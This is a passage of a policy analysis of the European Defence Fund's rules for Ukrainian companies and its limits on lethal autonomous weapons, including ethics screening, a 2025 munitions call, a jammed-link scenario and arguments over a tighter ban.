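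Security vetting becomes simpler for companies under Ukrainian control, because Ukraine no longer counts as an outside country. But a Ukrainian drone maker controlled by American investors would still need Kyiv to approve its security guarantees. This may be an obstacle for consortia working with start-ups that have raised money abroad.

Ukrainian companies have a good reason to prefer full membership rather than subcontracting, because under the Fund's 2021 regulation, the organisations that produce research results own them. A subcontractor's rights depend on its contract, so it could contribute knowledge from the front without gaining a claim to the finished design. The partnership that the EU and Ukraine signed in July 2026 includes further work on protecting intellectual property, but it does not change contracts that companies have already signed.

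Export controls could also slow joint work. The defence omnibus eases transfers inside the EU, but Ukraine is not a member, so a Ukrainian company that wants to send a prototype to a partner in Poland may still need separate export and import permission. Under the July partnership, the two sides promised to remove barriers to cooperation and promote joint production of drones by the end of 2026, but they have not replaced national export controls with a common licence.

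### The Kyiv office and BraveTech EU

The EU Defence Innovation Office in Kyiv puts Ukrainian companies in touch with European ones. According to European Pravda, the office helped Ukrainian partners join some of the projects selected in April 2026. The Fund's rules still determine what role a Ukrainian company can have in a consortium.

Companies can also get support from BraveTech EU, a joint innovation programme of the EU and Ukraine, which can cover all the costs of Ukrainian participants. It has €35.3 million under EDIP, almost 15 times the €2.4 million that Ukrainian firms could receive from the four munitions projects in the example above.

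In July 2026, BraveTech EU selected six companies for tests in conditions like those of the war: Soraccel, EdgeX Robotics, Smaesh, Kova Labs, Tempterno Defence and Rannon. The EU also announced the 18 founding members of its Drone Deal with Ukraine, a scheme for joint ventures. Nine are Ukrainian, including Athlon Avia, Skyfall and Vyriy. Selection for either scheme did not come with a grant from the Fund.

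## Does the war speed up military autonomy through the Fund?

The Fund's documents use the word "autonomous" for machines that do very different things. There are four levels to tell apart:

- remote control: a person steers the drone and decides what it attacks, as with a typical FPV drone
- autonomous navigation: the drone finds its own way, but a person chooses the target and orders the attack
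- autonomous target acquisition and engagement under meaningful human control: software finds targets and can carry out the attack, while people keep real control over whom or what it strikes
- fully autonomous weapons: the machine selects and attacks targets without that control

A drone can fly itself while a person makes every decision about targets, so funding better navigation does not necessarily mean funding weapons that pick their own targets. *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy West Point, defines lethal autonomous weapons by the lack of meaningful human control. European states agree in principle on the need for such control but differ over what it means in practice.

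### The limit in the Fund's rules

Article 10(6) of the Fund's regulation bars funding for any product that international law prohibits. It also excludes "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice of targets and the decision to attack, "when carrying out strikes against humans". The Fund may still support early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes". Such countermeasures probably include automatic interceptors of incoming missiles, but the regulation does not define the term, so the exception's scope is unclear.

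Parliament first proposed a stricter rule than the one adopted. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, a paper for the disarmament group Article 36, traces how the wording changed. The Commission's proposal mentioned lethal autonomous weapons only in its preamble. Parliament's first amendment would have excluded any such weapon without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets. The final text requires only the "possibility" of control, and its ban covers only strikes on people. A weapon that destroys an uncrewed radar station by itself would therefore fall outside the ban, though a crewed tank is a harder case.

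All 27 governments voted for the regulation, which Turek describes as the first binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. But it restricts only what the Fund pays for, so a government can still develop an excluded weapon with its own money.

Recent changes to the Fund's rules do not appear to have changed the limit. The mini-omnibus of December 2025 did not amend it or the article on ethics. The Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026) announced the adoption of the larger defence omnibus on 9 October. That omnibus changes how the Fund is run, for example by simplifying applications, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU defence laws promise speed, collaboration, and industrial growth* (2026). The preamble to the agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), covers award criteria,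 multi-year work programmes and testing in Ukraine, but not autonomous weapons. BILL's *Defence readiness and facilitating defence investments and conditions for defence industry*, an automated legislative tracker, lists 15 changes to the Fund's regulation, none of them to the article containing the limit or the one on ethics. But the list seems to follow the Commission's original proposal, so it is weaker evidence about the final law.

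### How ethics screening works

A consortium first assesses its own proposal. According to Turek, the guidelines include questions about which of a weapon's functions will be automated or autonomous, and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. Where AI supports human decisions, applicants must explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the process.

The Commission and independent experts then screen the answers and look more closely at proposals that raise serious ethical issues. The Commission must reject a proposal it finds ethically unacceptable. If it funds sensitive work, it must write the conditions into the grant agreement.

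Brunet (2024) calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise" in *The European Defence Fund*, a report by the Catalan peace research centre Centre Delàs with the European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT). In May 2024 ENAAT asked for the documents behind the ethics reviews of 101 projects. The Commission first refused to release three internal documents, then released them in August after ENAAT appealed. Brunet found that they were mostly lists of treaties and references and set no minimum requirements for an ethical assessment.

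Answering Özlem Demirel, a left-wing member of the European Parliament, the Commission said that funded projects comply with international law. It added that it had not rejected any proposal after giving it conditional ethics approval, and it declined to name the experts.

The lack of rejections is weak evidence that the screening is lax, because companies that know the rule have little reason to propose a banned weapon. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because the regulation requires ethics procedures to be "as transparent as possible", yet outsiders cannot see how the Commission decides whether human control is meaningful.

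### What the munitions topic asks for

For its €49 million munitions topic in 2025, the Commission required every proposal to address affordable technologies for autonomous flight control and for "autonomous target acquisition and autonomous engagement capability", all "with meaningful human control". It also barred proposals from addressing fully autonomous weapon systems.

That ban is broader than the one in the regulation because the Commission did not limit it to strikes on people. It also prevents a consortium from proposing a fully autonomous anti-tank weapon.

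Other parts of the topic encourage giving software more to do. Proposals should consider machine learning and swarming. The weapons should also need as few people as possible. The Commission gives the example of a "sub-unitary" number of operators per shot, meaning fewer than one, so that one person can use several munitions at once.

The Commission defines loitering munitions in the topic, but not "fully autonomous" or "meaningful human control". Neither term is among the regulation's 24 definitions.

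### One person, twenty munitions and a jammed link

Suppose one soldier sends twenty munitions towards an area with enemy vehicles and infantry, and the enemy jams the radio link. Using one operator for twenty munitions is well within what the Commission asked for. The munitions should be able to keep flying without satellite navigation. The Commission also wanted a link that resists jamming, but any link could fail.

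The topic does not say what the munitions must do next. Whether people are still in control depends on what the soldier decided before losing contact:

- The soldier had picked out a particular vehicle. The munition completes an attack that a person chose, but nobody can call it off if civilians come close.
- The soldier had approved an area, a time limit and a type of target, such as tanks. The munition decides which tank to hit.
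- The soldier had approved nothing beyond the launch. A munition that now attacks whatever it finds is fully autonomous, and the topic excludes it.

The middle case is difficult because some would call the limits on area, time and target type meaningful control, while others would want a person to approve each target. The regulation's word "possibility" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the soldier could have controlled the weapon over a working link, or that control must still be possible when the weapon strikes. The first reading would allow almost any weapon that has a radio link and can be switched off, but the phrase "when carrying out strikes" favours the second.

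A fail-safe could settle the matter by stopping a munition from starting a new attack once it loses contact. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design IV* recommends building fail-safes and audit logs into weapons from the earliest design phases. The Commission did not require a fail-safe in the munitions topic. The military objection is that an enemy could then stop all twenty munitions with a jammer.

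Human control could also become a formality even if the link holds. If all twenty munitions find targets within the same minute, the soldier has an average of three seconds to judge each target. The topic sets no maximum number of munitions per person and no minimum time for a decision.

The Commission can still deal with these points in the grant agreements.

### The case for acceleration

Defense News read the April 2026 awards as a sign that the EU's priorities included drones and autonomy, and linked the munitions projects to a lesson from Ukraine. For the war to be speeding up military autonomy through the Fund, four things have to be true:

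1. The war rewards weapons that work without a radio link and need few operators.
2. Those conditions favour autonomy on board the weapon.
3. The Fund turns such lessons into calls.
4. The Fund's projects reach armed forces.

There is battlefield evidence that resistance to jamming is worthwhile. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian-Estonian start-up turns recon copters into precision killers that outsmart jammers* (2025) describes munitions from the start-up Deftak that let ordinary reconnaissance drones strike accurately under heavy jamming. Ukrainian forces were already using the munitions, which were reportedly ten times as cost-efficient as traditional alternatives. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from a story about the company raising money. The story does not show that the munitions choose their own targets or need fewer operators.

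The evidence on operators is weaker. Airbus (2026) promotes AI that turns drone operators into "mission managers", but this is a manufacturer's marketing and doesn't show what has worked at the front.

Jamming is a good reason to automate navigation, and perhaps the final approach to a target that a person has chosen. It is a weaker reason to let software choose the target, because armies can avoid jamming in other ways. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot affect and which leave the pilot in control. A shortage of operators is a stronger reason for automated targeting, since one person cannot watch twenty video feeds at once.

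### What the Fund's other autonomy topics show

The Commission justified the munitions topic by citing the fighting in Ukraine, which is clear evidence that the Fund turns lessons from the war into calls for proposals. The other recent work on autonomy is mostly about moving, sensing and surviving. In the table, the STRATUS figure is the project's announced value, the 2024 figure is for grants awarded, and the rest are topic budgets.

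| Topic or project | Year of call | Sum (€m) | What the machines should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone navigation | 2024 | 26.7 | Find their way using several sensors |
| Casualty evacuation | 2025 | 10.0 | Assess, collect and transport the wounded |
| STRATUS | 2025 | 19.9 | Keep a swarm working under cyber and electronic attack |
| Affordable mass munitions | 2025 | 49.0 | Find and attack targets under human control |
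| Robot and drone swarms | 2026 | 30.0 | Detect threats and suggest actions |

The casualty evacuation topic comes closest to automating a life-and-death decision that doesn't involve a weapon. The European Commission wanted unmanned vehicles that could reach the wounded where the enemy blocks satellite signals and communications. Proposals should also examine "fully autonomous battlefield triage", in which software ranks the wounded by urgency. Article 10(6) does not apply, because triage is not a strike. The Commission wrote that consortia "should", rather than "must", consider the ethics and who would be responsible.

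STRATUS, the cyber defence project with a Ukrainian subcontractor, has the most direct link to the front. According to its coordinator, the technology company Nortal, 13 partners will work on it for 36 months. The project closely matches a 2025 topic on risk, robustness and resilience for autonomous vehicles. STRATUS does not involve choosing targets, but a drone swarm that can survive an attack is more useful to an army, regardless of what the drones carry.

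The European Commission's *2026 call topic descriptions* (2025) offer €23 million to teams working on swarms of small robots and drones, and €7 million to the organiser of the tests. The swarms should deploy themselves, combine data from their sensors and identify threats. They could also suggest plans, which an operator would have to validate. The grants cannot pay for system prototypes.

The main objection to this claim is that the EU was already interested in military autonomy before the invasion. Two earlier projects, DRONEDGE-E and OCEAN2020, both involved it. Brunet examined six of the largest projects from the Fund's 2021 round, worth a total of €396.7 million, and found that four involved innovative technologies such as AI. Because that round predates the invasion, these projects support Brunet's worries about AI but not the claim that the war caused the EU's interest in autonomy.

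Work on jamming also has earlier origins. The Royal Military Academy's *STEALTH Project* describes €4 million of research, from 2023 to 2027, on drone swarms that can cope when an enemy jams satellite navigation. Preparations for its funding round must have begun before the invasion, although the consortium may have written its bid afterwards.

Some later projects, such as AI-WASP, continue this work. Led by the Finnish company Patria, AI-WASP aims to improve "decision-making autonomy" in unmanned air and ground systems, according to its Estonian partner Cybernetica. The war has probably affected the purpose of the Fund's autonomy work more than whether the Fund supports it. In 2025, a new topic combined autonomous targeting with cheap weapons for use in large numbers.

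### Do the results reach armed forces?

The claim that the war speeds up military autonomy through the Fund is the weakest step in the argument. The munitions projects are unlikely to finish their prototypes before about the end of 2028, and even small projects have taken years. ALTISS, a surveillance swarm project chosen in 2021, ended in December 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-funded drone swarms promise faster threat detection*. The article lists it under the Fund's 2021 call, but the Commission's award list puts it in the Fund's forerunner programme. Either way, companies proposed it before the invasion.

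The purchase intentions that governments declare at the prototype stage are not binding. Brunet therefore overstates the rule in arguing that the arms industry is guaranteed future sales because member states will have to buy the results.

National budgets and private firms offer shorter routes than the Fund. The European Defence Agency's *European Defence Matters* (2026) reports that 18 EU countries are working together to buy and develop loitering munitions. Deftak's weapon was already in use when the company raised €600,000 from Darkstar, an investor unconnected to the Fund. That is ten times the maximum a Ukrainian firm can receive through a munitions project's competition. As a strategic partner of Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation platform, Airbus has access to Ukrainian developers without a Fund consortium.

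The defence omnibus could narrow the gap. The agreed text makes the cost of tests in Ukraine eligible for funding, backdated to 1 January 2025. It also gives governments access to the results of projects they help pay for, so that they can judge whether the technology is useful.

The Fund could also speed up autonomy even if none of its prototypes enter service. The 2026 swarm topic, for example, requires field tests and shared databases, and engineers can use what they learn in later national contracts. This effect is plausible but hard to measure. For now, the war is more likely to be speeding up autonomy in European forces through national purchases and private companies, while the Fund contributes research that may matter later.

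### Should the limit be tighter?

The European Parliament has long wanted an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, not just a funding rule. It called for a ban in 2018 and pressed for talks on a binding treaty on 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion. A Parliament report covered by the defence publisher Janes took the same view, because humans must decide between life and death. The law firm CMS lists Austria among those calling for strict limits, but notes that autonomous systems can reduce the danger to soldiers.

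The think tank cep is more sceptical. Its *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* argues that limits that Western countries adopt alone would burden countries unequally without making war more humane or improving deterrence, unless other countries make commitments that outsiders can verify. This is a serious objection to a general ban on European forces using such weapons, but a weaker one to the Fund's limit, which leaves national programmes alone and still allows autonomous targeting under human control. cep also gives a reason for keeping people in charge, citing preliminary evidence that large language models make overconfident targeting recommendations in live operations.

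A treaty could tighten the Fund's limit on autonomous weapons without a new EU law, because the regulation already excludes weapons that international law prohibits. The regulation's preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, says eligibility should follow developments in international law.

Brunet wants independent civilian experts to examine every AI system the Fund supports, because such systems are not fully reliable or explainable. In its replies to members of Parliament, the Commission has cited its ethics reviews and the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI. It also said that in EPIIC, a fighter cockpit project, pilots would always supervise the unmanned aircraft under their responsibility. But pilots need a working link to supervise an aircraft, and a general promise of supervision does not specify what a weapon may do when there is no link.

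Turek's more modest proposal is that the Fund's officials explain in international talks how they apply the test of meaningful human control. They could do so without revealing any weapon's design, for instance by saying whether a munition that has lost contact with its operator may still choose which tank to hit.
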